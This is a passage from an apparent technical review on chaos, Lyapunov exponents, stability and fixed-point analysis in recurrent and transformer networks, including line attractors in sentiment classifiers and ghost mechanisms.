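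The result also depends on the choice of distance. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9 apart by ordinary distance but have a cosine distance of zero. For nearly parallel vectors, cosine distance is about half the square of the angle, so if the angle grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per step, the cosine distance grows at a rate of 1. Jaca and colleagues fit their exponents to cosine distance, so these should be about twice what ordinary distance would give for the same vectors scaled to equal length, though the sign is the same.

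They also tried distances between whole stretches of trajectory, including one that aligns sequences running at different speeds. Some of these distances showed the runs separating gradually, and others showed a sudden step where the generated words first differed. Over a very long run, the choice between ordinary measures of length would not affect the exponent, because two such measures differ by at most a constant factor, whose effect per step fades with more steps. Twelve layers are too few for it to fade. A tenfold difference in scale between the first and last layers adds ln(10)/12, about 0.19, to the per-layer exponent. A result is therefore safer if it keeps its sign under several distances.

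Paired runs can also detect something a Jacobian cannot. As Engelken and colleagues point out, a network can damp infinitesimal changes and still respond strongly to larger ones. For example, near either attractor of the one-unit network h → tanh(2h), the exponent is about −1.8, which is strongly ordered, yet runs that start at +0.01 and −0.01 end up 1.9 apart, one at each attractor. Text generation is similar in that only the chosen tokens carry over from step to step. In paired runs of a reasoning model, Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves fitted poorly, and they counted the tokens until the two runs first differed.

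### Recurrence plots and correlation dimension

The remaining methods work from one recorded trajectory. A recurrence plot has a dot at position (i, j) wherever the states at steps i and j are closer than some threshold. A repeating trajectory produces long diagonal lines, because when two states match, the states that follow them also match. In a chaotic trajectory, states that match soon diverge, so the diagonals are short. Pure noise produces scattered dots. Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that 3% or 5% of all pairs count as close, which makes plots from different layers and distances comparable.

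Farid tested how well such plots separate regimes in a driven mass on a nonlinear spring, at three noise levels, and in GPT-2, at three temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). For the spring, the median determinism, which is the fraction of dots that lie on diagonal lines, was 0.97, 0.48 and 0.42 as the noise rose. For GPT-2, it was 0.67 when the text was stuck in a loop, 0.32 when it was coherent and 0.17 when it was incoherent. The power spectrum, which measures how strongly a signal varies at each frequency, distinguished only the loops in GPT-2, because coherent and incoherent text gave the same almost flat spectrum.

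Correlation dimension is estimated from the same pairs of states, by measuring how the fraction of pairs closer than a distance ε changes as ε shrinks. Halving ε halves this fraction if the points lie along a line, and cuts it to a quarter if they fill a surface. The dimension is the slope of the log of this fraction plotted against log ε. For a chaotic attractor, it is usually not a whole number.

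The amount of data this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. A trajectory of 3,000 tokens contains about 4.5 million pairs of points. If the points filled a ten-dimensional cube evenly, only about one pair in four billion would be closer than a tenth of the cube's width, so there would almost certainly be none to count. For this reason, Engelken and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for large networks and calculate the dimension from the Lyapunov spectrum instead. Jaca and colleagues found that their estimates changed with the distance measure, and they treat the estimates as a sign of structure rather than as precise values.

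A low correlation dimension does not prove chaos either, because a random process can have one too. In a random walk through a thousand dimensions, the typical distance between two points grows as the square root of the number of steps between them. The number of pairs closer than ε therefore grows as ε², which gives the walk a correlation dimension of 2.

Researchers studying a natural system such as the weather may have nothing better than these plots to distinguish noise from chaos. In a neural network, they can remove the noise by giving two recurrent runs the same input sequence or by making a language model always choose the most likely token. If runs from slightly different starting points still separate, while runs from identical starting points do not, the separation cannot be due to chance.

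### Costs and the comparison with an untrained network

Vogt and colleagues timed the QR method on single-layer LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network with gates) that predicted either the next character of *War and Peace* or motion-capture data. Running it on ten sequences of 100 steps took about 4% as long as training the network. The factoring was the slowest part, so doing it only every ten steps would cut the time almost tenfold. The 4% figure depends on having a formula for the Jacobian.

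| Measure | Work required | Practical size |
|---|---|---|
| QR method, full spectrum | A Jacobian for every step, and factoring whose cost rises with the cube of the number of units | Recurrent networks up to a few thousand units; Engelken and colleagues mostly used 1,000 |
| Power iteration | 10 to 50 rounds, each costing a few runs of the layer or stack | Any model whose weights are available; Farid used a two-core processor for models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and Jaca and colleagues used one older GPU for a model of 1.5 billion |
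| Two runs | Twice the cost of an ordinary run, repeated for many pairs | Any model whose internal state can be altered and recorded |
| Recurrence plot | One run, then comparisons that rise with the square of its length | Any model whose states can be recorded |
| Correlation dimension | The same comparisons, with data needs that grow exponentially with the dimension | Any size of model, but only trajectories of a few dimensions |

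Farid's power iteration took little compute partly because it used only eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens. Context length can affect the result as well as the compute required. Jaca and colleagues found that the largest stretching factor of attention grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, so comparisons between models should use contexts of the same length.

None of these measurements shows by itself that training produced the result, because a network's design and random starting weights already make some layers stretch more than others. In the Pythia models, Farid found that stretching decreased with depth before any training, so the same pattern in a trained model would not be evidence of something learned. Researchers can check this by repeating the measurement, with the same inputs and settings, on the network as it was before training. This is easy with Pythia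 because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Where no early checkpoint exists, researchers can fill the same architecture with fresh random weights, as Farid did in another experiment with GPT-2.

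## Are trained recurrent networks chaotic?

A trained recurrent network can be chaotic when it runs on its own and stable when it processes text. It can also be stable along one path through its states and chaotic along others. Whether it is chaotic therefore depends on its input, the task it has learned and the part of the state space it visits.

### With and without input

Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, showed that an LSTM with only two units can be chaotic. They gave it large random weights and ran it with no input, and its states settled on a strange attractor, the kind of endlessly detailed set that chaotic systems produce. They then started 100,000 copies within about a ten-millionth of a single state. After 200 steps, the copies had spread over essentially the whole attractor.

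Weights that large are unusual, so they repeated the test on an LSTM with 228 units that had learned to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words of English. They set every input to zero and started two copies of the network in states about a ten-millionth apart. The copies agreed for a while and then separated, and neither settled into a repeating pattern in the 1,600 steps plotted. When the network received real words instead, two copies that started far apart converged after about 70 words.

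Training probably created this chaos. The network's forget gates, which set how much of each unit's memory survives a step, started at about 0.73, and its other weights started small. Linearising the untrained network at its zero state gives a largest eigenvalue of about 0.8, so without input its activity would have died away. The evidence is otherwise thin, because it comes from one network and Laurent and von Brecht plotted a single unit instead of calculating a Lyapunov exponent. A network that predicts words also wouldn't normally receive a long run of zero inputs.

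Input suppresses chaos in random networks too, and Engelken and colleagues give two reasons. A fluctuating input pushes more units towards the flat ends of tanh, where they pass on little of any difference they receive. It also keeps changing the state, so successive Jacobians are less alike and a difference is less likely to be stretched along the same direction twice. In their simulations of 1,000 units, the largest exponent fell steadily as the input grew stronger, and no exponent was positive once the input was strong enough.

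Vogt and colleagues trained 60 LSTMs on *War and Peace*, with randomly chosen learning rates and amounts of dropout. They measured each trained network's Lyapunov spectrum on real input and compared it with the network's error on text it had not seen. The error was lower where the largest exponent was closer to zero. They also trained 30 LSTMs to predict motion-capture recordings, varying the size of the initial weights. There, networks with a higher mean across all the exponents had lower error.

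Vogt and colleagues had expected this difference between the tasks. To predict characters, a network has to carry a little information over many steps, and one slowly fading direction may be enough. Motion capture involves relationships between many measurements at once, so more of the spectrum should matter. Slow directions also help training. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) explains that error signals sent back along a direction with an exponent near zero neither fade nor grow much. Vogt and colleagues say that this explanation of their text result still needs testing. The learning rate and dropout also affect the error in other ways, so the correlation does not show that moving an exponent towards zero would improve a network.

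They also suggest using the spectrum early in training to predict which networks will do well, because its general shape settles within the first few passes through the data. However, the largest exponent, which is the useful one for text, settles considerably later than the mean exponent.

### What a network loses if it must be stable

If an LSTM is stable whenever it reads text, its capacity for chaos may be unnecessary. Laurent and von Brecht tested this by building a network that cannot be chaotic without input. Its update is

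hₜ = θₜ ⊙ tanh(hₜ₋₁) + ηₜ ⊙ tanh(W xₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies unit by unit, and θ and η are gates with values between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each step. Without input the second term vanishes. Since tanh never enlarges a number and the gate stays below some limit less than 1, every unit then shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The state goes to zero from any starting point.

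This chaos-free network did almost as well as an LSTM with the same number of weights. On the Penn Treebank, it had a perplexity of 106.3, against 105.1 for the LSTM. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. In larger versions trained with dropout, the scores were 74.9 and 74.3. The chaos-free network was behind in all four comparisons, by at most 1.5%.

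Laurent and von Brecht conclude that the ability to be chaotic cannot explain why LSTMs predict words well. This is reasonable, since their trained LSTM was not chaotic while processing text. But their proof covers only the network when it receives no input. With input, the states of two runs on the same words could in principle diverge, because the gates depend on the state.

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, imposed a stricter condition. They call a network stable if its update F always brings two states closer together, whatever the input x:

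‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ c · ‖h − h′‖, with c below 1

In a simple tanh network, the difference between any two hidden states that receive the same inputs shrinks at every step if the recurrent weight matrix shrinks vectors in every direction. A negative Lyapunov exponent is a weaker property, because it allows a small difference to grow for some steps as long as it shrinks on average.

Miller and Hardt proved that a feed-forward network can approximate any stable recurrent one. Suppose the recurrent network has read a long text, and a copy starts from zero and reads only the last k words. Both apply the same updates to those k words, so the gap between their states shrinks by at least the factor c each time. At the start of the k words, the gap is the size of the first network's state. If one input can move the state by at most B, that size is at most B + cB + c²B + …, which adds up to B/(1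 − c). After k words the gap is therefore at most

cᵏ · B/(1 − c)

With B = 1, the bound falls below 0.01 after 66 words if c = 0.9 and after 917 words if c = 0.99. The copy uses a fixed window of inputs, so a feed-forward network k layers deep can do the same calculation. The bound also means that a stable network has no long-term memory, because inputs from before the window hardly affect its state.

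Miller and Hardt also prove that gradient descent on the full network and on the truncated copy leads to nearly the same weights, provided the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the training steps. Learning rates usually fall more slowly than that, and Miller and Hardt give examples of stable networks for which the bound on the difference between the weights then fails.

"Stable Recurrent Models" (Miller and Hardt) tests whether requiring stability hurts performance. It tunes and trains ordinary recurrent networks on four tasks, then retrains them with the same settings while forcing the weights back into the stable range after every update.

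| Task and measure | Simple network, unconstrained | Simple network, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, error (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

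The simple networks lost almost no performance when constrained to be stable, and they became better at predicting words. The LSTMs lost little on music and airline queries but a lot on language. Miller and Hardt argue that the gap on language is illusory because the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable on real text. They searched for the pairs of states that real inputs would push furthest apart, and found that even these came closer together over about 80 characters or 100 words.

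That does not remove the gap in the table. A network whose states converge over 80 steps can still let differences between them persist or grow for the first 50, which it may need to do to track a sentence. The condition imposed on the LSTMs was also stricter than stability requires, as Miller and Hardt acknowledge. Their results support the view that networks trained on text forget their distant past, but also suggest that forcing a network to forget at every step is harmful.

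A less restrictive condition seems to cost less. Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the example of a two-unit network with the weights

A = (0.8  1)
  (0   0.8)

The matrix stretches some directions by a factor of 1.44, so the network fails Miller and Hardt's test. But if we measure the size of a change by counting its square in the second unit ten times as much as its square in the first, every change shrinks at each step. Revay and Manchester let training find a suitable weighting along with the network. On a simulated system, limiting the largest stretching factor to 1 severely hindered training, but their constraint did not. In predicting the movement of a person's left leg from the other limbs, their networks were more accurate than both unconstrained networks and ones with the stricter limit. Some of the unconstrained networks had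 unbounded errors. Part of the improvement may come from the new way they wrote and initialised the networks.

Failing Miller and Hardt's test does not make a network chaotic either. The one-unit network h → tanh(2h) fails it because differences near zero double at each step. But the network then settles at one of its two attractors, and so keeps the sign of its starting value. No network that sees only a finite window of past inputs could retain that sign indefinitely. A recurrent network can therefore have long-term memory without chaos, by settling into one of several attractors.

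### Tasks that are themselves chaotic

Some tasks require chaos. Scientists train recurrent networks to imitate physical systems, such as the weather or an electrical circuit, so that the network produces the same kind of behaviour when it runs on its own. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) states that if the system is chaotic, a network with no positive Lyapunov exponent has failed to reproduce it.

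This makes training difficult, because the exponent and the training signal depend on the same product of Jacobians. To adjust a weight, gradient descent has to know how its effect on the state at an early step r changed the error at a later step t. The contribution is

(slope of the error at step t) × Jₜ ⋯ Jᵣ₊₁ × (direct effect of the weight at step r)

The middle term grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λ(t − r)), where λ is the largest exponent. If λ is +0.1, the Jacobians multiply a signal from 100 steps back by about 22,000, and if λ is −0.1 they divide it by the same amount.

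Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved that gradients in a network with a chaotic attractor always diverge as the sequence grows longer. The result applies to LSTMs as well as to simple networks, so gates do not solve the problem. Gradients stay bounded in a network that settles to a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle, though the influence of the starting state fades exponentially. A network can therefore store a lasting memory by settling into one of several attractors, but gradient descent has trouble learning to use that memory because the error signal fades.

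Their remedy is to interrupt the growth. Every so often during training, they replace the network's state with one calculated from the observed data, which brings the trajectory back on course and cuts the chain of Jacobians. They choose the interval from the largest exponent of the data:

interval = ln 2/λ

For a temperature record from a weather station in Jena, Germany, λ was about 0.017, which means a small error doubles in about 41 steps.

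They tested this on simulated chaotic systems and on the temperature record, using three types of network. Because no model can forecast a chaotic system exactly for long, they compared the overall shape of the attractor and the frequencies in the signal. On the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, an LSTM reproduced the attractor well with an interval of 30 steps and badly with 5 or 200. The best intervals generally agreed with the formula. The usual remedy, capping the size of the gradient (gradient clipping), worked much worse, even in LSTMs.

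The theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length. In practice, the size of the problem depends on the exponent. At 0.017 per step, the signal grows only about 30-fold over 200 steps, which is manageable. In a strongly chaotic system, it would grow more than that in a few steps.

These results are compatible with Miller and Hardt's. Their language models received the true previous word or character at every step, and a network that is always given the true past can predict a chaotic series one step ahead without being chaotic itself. Mikhaeil and colleagues wanted networks that could continue the series without those true values. Either a stable network or a chaotic one can therefore suit the same data, depending on whether the network has to predict the next value or generate the whole series.

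### Stable paths through a chaotic network

Training can also remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic random network of 200 units to produce a sine wave. Before training, its activity moved over a high-dimensional attractor. Afterwards, it followed a closed loop, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero, as in any regular oscillation. Disturbances died out in every direction except along the loop.

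The training method also affects stability. In a second experiment, Engelken and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to respond to a brief pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. They compared three methods: backpropagation through time, the standard gradient method; FORCE, which adjusts only a feedback loop from the network's output; and full-FORCE, which adjusts all the recurrent weights so that each unit imitates one in a separate teacher network. The largest Lyapunov exponent was most negative with full-FORCE, so those networks had the most stable activity. Engelken and colleagues add that trained networks often have several attractors, so this stability holds only for small disturbances.

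In other cases, training suppresses chaos only where the network needs to be reliable. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) started with ten chaotic random networks of 800 units each. They gave each network a 50-millisecond pulse and recorded every unit's activity for the next two seconds. To make this activity repeatable, they then adjusted the recurrent weights until the units reproduced their recorded activity from different starting states.

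Before training, the average exponent after the pulse was 7.12 per second, which means that small differences doubled about every tenth of a second. After training, it was 0.05, and the networks followed almost the same path each time, even with moderate noise in all the units. A pulse not used in training still led to chaos, although the exponent fell from 7.29 to 3.05. Between eight and ten seconds after the training pulse, long after the trained period, eight of the ten networks were chaotic and the other two had settled into repeating cycles.

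Laje and Buonomano call the trained path "locally stable", but their measurements show only that chaos had roughly disappeared there. The exponent there was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.45, and in one network nearby trajectories still diverged. The evidence that the trained path differs from the others is much stronger. Because of this difference, an exponent averaged over a long run of such a network would be positive and would not reflect the two seconds in which the network did what it had learned.

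The stable path helped the networks keep time. When Laje and Buonomano trained an output unit to fire at a set delay after the pulse, the longest delay the networks could manage was on average five times as long as with two other training methods. But their method doesn't use gradient descent on a task, and they don't consider it biologically plausible, so the result is better evidence of what recurrent networks can do with the right weights than of what ordinary training tends to produce.

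The random initial weights may also influence whether a trained network ends up ordered or chaotic. Xie and colleagues scaled up the weights in their networks and measured the largest Lyapunov exponent. When the weights were normally distributed, the exponent rose steeply once chaos began. When they were heavy-tailed, with a few very strong connections as in the brain, it rose slowly, so the networks stayed close to the edge of chaos over a wider range of weight strengths. With the heaviest tails they tried, scaling the weights up far enough appeared to make the network stable again.

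The heavy-tailed networks had this robustness, but they also had fewer exponents near zero, and their chaotic attractors had fewer dimensions, so fewer independent directions could hold information for a long time. Xie and colleagues predict that such networks would suit tasks like remembering a yes-or-no decision, and that storing many separate memories would require a larger network or more ordinary weights. They studied only untrained networks, so it is unknown whether the wide range near the edge of chaos survives training. Training probably moved Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM from rest into chaos, and it did the reverse in Engelken and colleagues' sine-wave network.

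## Can a recurrent network's computation be read from its fixed points?

A Lyapunov exponent reveals little about what a network computes, because a network that stores a switch setting and one that ignores its input can both have strongly negative exponents. Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed starting from the states at which a trained network stops or nearly stops, in *Opening the Black Box*. Close to such a state, the Jacobian alone describes the motion well, and a matrix is much easier to analyse than a nonlinear network. Combined, a few of these local descriptions may explain how the whole network does its task.

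### Searching for states that barely move

Attractors are usually easy to find because the network settles into one if left to run. Saddles are harder to find. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others, so a running network drifts past it. Sussillo and Barak's method finds both.

1. Freeze the weights and hold the input constant, often at zero.
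2. Run the network on its task and record the states it passes through.
3. Take one of these states, h, and calculate how far it would move in the next step. If F is the network's update, the quantity to calculate is q = ½‖F(h) − h‖².
4. Adjust the state, not the weights, so that q falls. If q reaches zero to within rounding error, the state is a fixed point. If q stays above zero but is very small, the state is a slow point.
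5. Repeat from several hundred other starting states and discard duplicates.
6. Calculate the Jacobian at each point, along with its eigenvectors (the directions it stretches or shrinks without turning) and its eigenvalues (the factors by which it does so).

A small change along an eigenvector dies out if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The same reasoning applies to Sussillo and Barak's networks, which evolve in continuous time. There, q is half the squared speed, and a small change dies out if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive.

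The one-unit network h → tanh(2h) shows how the search differs from running the network. Started at h = 0.1, the network moves away from the unstable fixed point at zero and settles near 0.96. The search, started at the same point, moves to zero because q decreases in that direction.

### A memory with three switches

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs. The network therefore has to store one of eight combinations of signs until the next pulse arrives.

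The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles that repelled the state along one direction and attracted it along the other 999. The remaining two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just to either side of a saddle, it moved to a different memory on each side.

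This suggested that a pulse changes the memory by pushing the state past a saddle. To test the idea, they increased the pulse for one transition from 0 to 1 in small steps. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new memory. The training objective did not specify attractors or saddles, and training produced more than one saddle between some pairs of memories, which a hand-designed memory would not need.

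A fixed point can also explain activity that never comes near it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, chosen by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the network's state travelled around. Each fixed point had two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues for these directions gives a rate of rotation, which closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce.

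### From eigenvalues to memory

Suppose a direction at a fixed point has an eigenvalue of 0.99. A change along it loses 1% of its size at every step, so 37% is left after 100 steps. The time constant is the number of steps a change takes to shrink to that fraction, which is 1/e:

time constant = 1 / |ln |eigenvalue||

An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. Small changes in an eigenvalue close to 1 therefore greatly change how long the memory lasts.

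If the network rests at the fixed point, the logarithm of each eigenvalue's magnitude is one of its Lyapunov exponents. An eigenvalue of magnitude 0.99 gives an exponent of about −0.01 per step. A network with one direction in which changes decay this slowly is near the edge of chaos by its largest exponent, even if changes in every other direction die out quickly. Eigenvalues describe only how a change eventually dies out, and a non-normal Jacobian can temporarily amplify it first.

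### Classifiers that add up evidence along a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. The paper covers four types of recurrent network trained on three collections of reviews. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

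Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the network's state. With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve. At each of them, changes in nearly every direction faded quickly. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of one, about 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction, compared with 17% along a direction with a time constant of 100 words.

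A row of fixed points like this is a line attractor. The network's state returns to the line if something pushes it off, but stays wherever it is put along the line. Words such as "delicious" push it towards one end and words such as "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. The network in effect counts positive and negative words, and the state's position at the end of the review determines whether the network classifies the review as positive or negative.

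The linear approximation makes this precise. A word x that arrives k steps before the end changes the final state by approximately

Σ (eigenvalue)ᵏ · r · (ℓ · Bx)

where the sum runs over the Jacobian's directions and Bx is the immediate push from the word. The vector ℓ (a left eigenvector) measures how much of that push belongs to a given direction, and r (the matching right eigenvector) is the direction itself. On the slow direction the eigenvalue is almost 1, so k hardly matters and a word counts about the same wherever it occurs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that ℓ separated positive from negative words and that r pointed along the line of fixed points.

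Counting words accounts for most of the networks' accuracy. On Yelp, a model that only adds up a fixed score for each word classified 93.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, the word-scoring model did better than all four recurrent networks.

### Words that change other words

A model that only adds up word scores cannot capture how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) showed that trained recurrent networks can use this kind of context. Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the accuracy of the paper's best network, a GRU (a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM), by about 4%, to roughly that of the word-scoring model.

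To see how word order could matter, they first trained networks on an artificial language. It had words worth −2 to +2, the word "extremely", which doubled the value of the next word, and the word "not", which reversed the sign of the next four. These two words pushed the network's state away from the line attractor instead of along it, and there the network responded differently to the next word. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the number of words each one modified.

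They then looked for the same effect in the network trained on Yelp. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much it changed the network's response to the words after it. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". After one of these words, the state returned to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions captured 96% of the variation in where these words sent the state.

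Neither direction appears in a plot of the two directions in which the state varies most. That plot captured about 90% of the network's activity but left out the part that processes "not". This is a serious weakness of any description judged only by how much activity it covers.

### Motifs shared between tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks of 128 or 256 units on 15 short tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle, waits, and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. A rule input specifies the task, and the other inputs are constant within each phase of a trial, apart from some noise, so Driscoll and colleagues could treat each phase as a separate system with its own fixed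 points.

During the wait, the fixed points formed a ring, with one position for each direction. This ring attractor is a line attractor joined end to end. At the signal to respond, the ring rotated into directions that affect the network's output. To test whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed one task's rule input into the other's in 20 small steps and followed the fixed points. The ring moved smoothly from one task to the other. They call such a reused structure a dynamical motif. Larger networks with no noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

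### Predicting an intervention

A description of 26 points or one line is clearly small enough to meet the size requirement set out earlier for an inspectable network. Of the other requirements, the studies differ most in whether they tested interventions.

| Study | Reproducing activity | Interventions | Range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, three switches | Not simulated from the fixed points alone | Varied the size of a pulse; started the network beside saddles | All 24 changes of a single switch |
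| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | About 10% error for one step; longer runs drift away | None on the internal state | Three collections of reviews, four network types |
| Maheswaranathan and Sussillo | A simple model with similar accuracy | Removed two directions from the state | Yelp test reviews; main analyses repeated in an LSTM |
| Driscoll and colleagues | Not simulated from the fixed points alone | Silenced groups of units; trained a new task through its rule input only | 15 tasks, 48 network designs |

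The 2019 study of sentiment mainly describes activity. It predicted the network's next state from the current one, but it did not disturb the state to test whether the network relied on the line attractor. In the follow-up, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo disturbed the state by removing, at every step of a review, the part that lay in the two directions associated with words like "not". The network stopped handling those words properly but still added up positive and negative ones.

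A smaller test had a better control. The network's starting state lies partly in the same two directions, which gives extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing that part of the starting state led to 68 fewer correct answers on the test set, or 0.17%, while removing two random directions did not reduce the number. The effect is tiny but specific to the directions identified in the analysis.

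Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also added what they had learned to the word-scoring model, giving it temporary extra weights after words like "not" and at the start and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.6% to 95.6%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. This shows that their description accounts for most of the accuracy the GRU gained by using word order, though similar accuracy does not prove that the two models compute in the same way.

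Driscoll and colleagues silenced groups of units that were most active in particular phases. Silencing the group involved in delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response, and the ring no longer rotated as it should. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since silencing units that are active in a task would probably harm that task whatever the mechanism. They also chose the boundaries between groups somewhat arbitrarily, and in two cases had to silence two groups together.

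Driscoll and colleagues' experiment on learning is more convincing. If motifs are reusable parts, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new task quickly without any change to its recurrent weights. They trained networks on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for "remember, then respond in the opposite direction", then trained only the rule input for that new task. These networks learned it about as fast as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks without the "opposite" motif learned much more slowly, and networks with no earlier training did worse still.

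### How slow is slow, and how local is local?

The line attractor consists of states that barely move, so which states it includes depends on the speed cut-off. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that researchers choose this cut-off subjectively. Sussillo and Barak call their own cut-off arbitrary. In a network that had to output the average of its last two inputs, they accepted states with q up to 10⁻⁴. A state at that limit moves at a speed of about 0.014, so it could travel about 0.4 in a 30-second trial, compared with about 0.013 at a cut-off of 10⁻⁷.

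The length of the task provides a less arbitrary standard, because it matters little whether a state is exactly fixed if it would hardly move before the task ends. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also checked that other cut-offs gave similar results. A study that reports neither its cut-off nor how far its slow points drift during a trial does not answer this objection.

Marraffa and colleagues also object that a linear approximation holds only near a fixed point, not near a slow point, and that no single linear system can contain two separate attractors or a chaotic one. The sentiment networks support part of this criticism. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with its linear approximations for a whole review, small errors built up and accuracy became much worse. A linear network trained directly on the same task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the drop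 came from the approximation rather than from the limits of linear networks.

It can also be unclear which fixed point to use, because the standard search lists the points without matching them to states. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, address this by training two more parts along with the network, a function that picks a fixed point for each state and a linear model that switches between those points. On a version of the three-switch task, the linear model had much less error when run through entire trials than the standard method had over single steps. But the extra training pushes the network towards behaviour that linear pieces can describe, so the method helps with building a more readable network and not with inspecting an existing one.

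Marraffa and colleagues instead fit a small nonlinear model to an existing network. Near a fixed point, the state often falls quickly onto a curved surface with few dimensions and then moves slowly along it. They find this surface from simulated runs and fit a polynomial equation to the motion on it. In one example, a 100-unit network receives two signals and a cue indicating which one matters, and must report the sign of that signal. While the signal was on, a fifth-degree polynomial equation in one variable reproduced the network's runs with a normalised error of about 0.03.

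The reduced model improves the fit and also changes the explanation. In an earlier account of such networks, the signal pushes the state along a line attractor towards one choice or the other. In the reduced model, the signal moves an unstable fixed point that separates two attractors, and the choice depends on which side of that point the state starts. For one weak signal, the direct push was towards the wrong choice, but the model still predicted the right one. Marraffa and colleagues mapped the boundary between the two choices in the full network by calculating finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which are high where neighbouring states go on to different attractors.

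This result does not show that the line-attractor account of the sentiment networks is wrong. Those are different networks, and a line that drifts over 1,000 words is effectively fixed over a 175-word review. The reduced models also need a known fixed point to start from, and the published examples have 100 units and inputs that stay constant apart from small noise.

### Ghosts of fixed points

A network can also hold information without any fixed point. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, study states where the speed is lowest but not zero, and where every direction except the direction of travel attracts. They call such a state a ghost, because it often lies where two fixed points have merged and vanished. The simplest case has one variable κ, which changes at the rate

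dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is negative, there are two fixed points. They meet when r is zero, and there are none when r is positive. But a state that starts at zero still takes π/(2√r) time units to escape. With r = 0.0001, this is about 157 time units, which may be all the memory a task needs. Making r four times smaller doubles the delay.

A search for exact fixed points alone would find nothing in this system and miss its memory. Sussillo and Barak's search avoids this problem because it minimises speed, and they gave a two-variable example of a ghost. But at r = 0.0001, q is 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ would classify the ghost as a fixed point. That classification is wrong, but the behaviour it predicts is nearly right over a few dozen time units.

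On memory tasks, a network's performance often stays flat for a long time and then improves suddenly. Dinc and colleagues found that, in networks with simple recurrent weights, ghosts appeared shortly before the improvement. A network may therefore do its task through a ghost at one stage of training and through real fixed points at another, so an abrupt change in its fixed points between two checkpoints need not mean that its behaviour has changed much.

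### When there are too many fixed points

Random networks are harder to read this way because they have many more fixed points once they become chaotic. In *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, Wainrib and Touboul (2012) calculated the average number of fixed points in a network of n units with connection strength σ. Below the critical strength of 1, there is a single fixed point. Just above it, they estimated the number as about e^(n(σ−1)²). The largest Lyapunov exponent also grows in proportion to (σ−1)² near the boundary, and they suggested that chaos arises as the network's state wanders among a huge number of saddle points.

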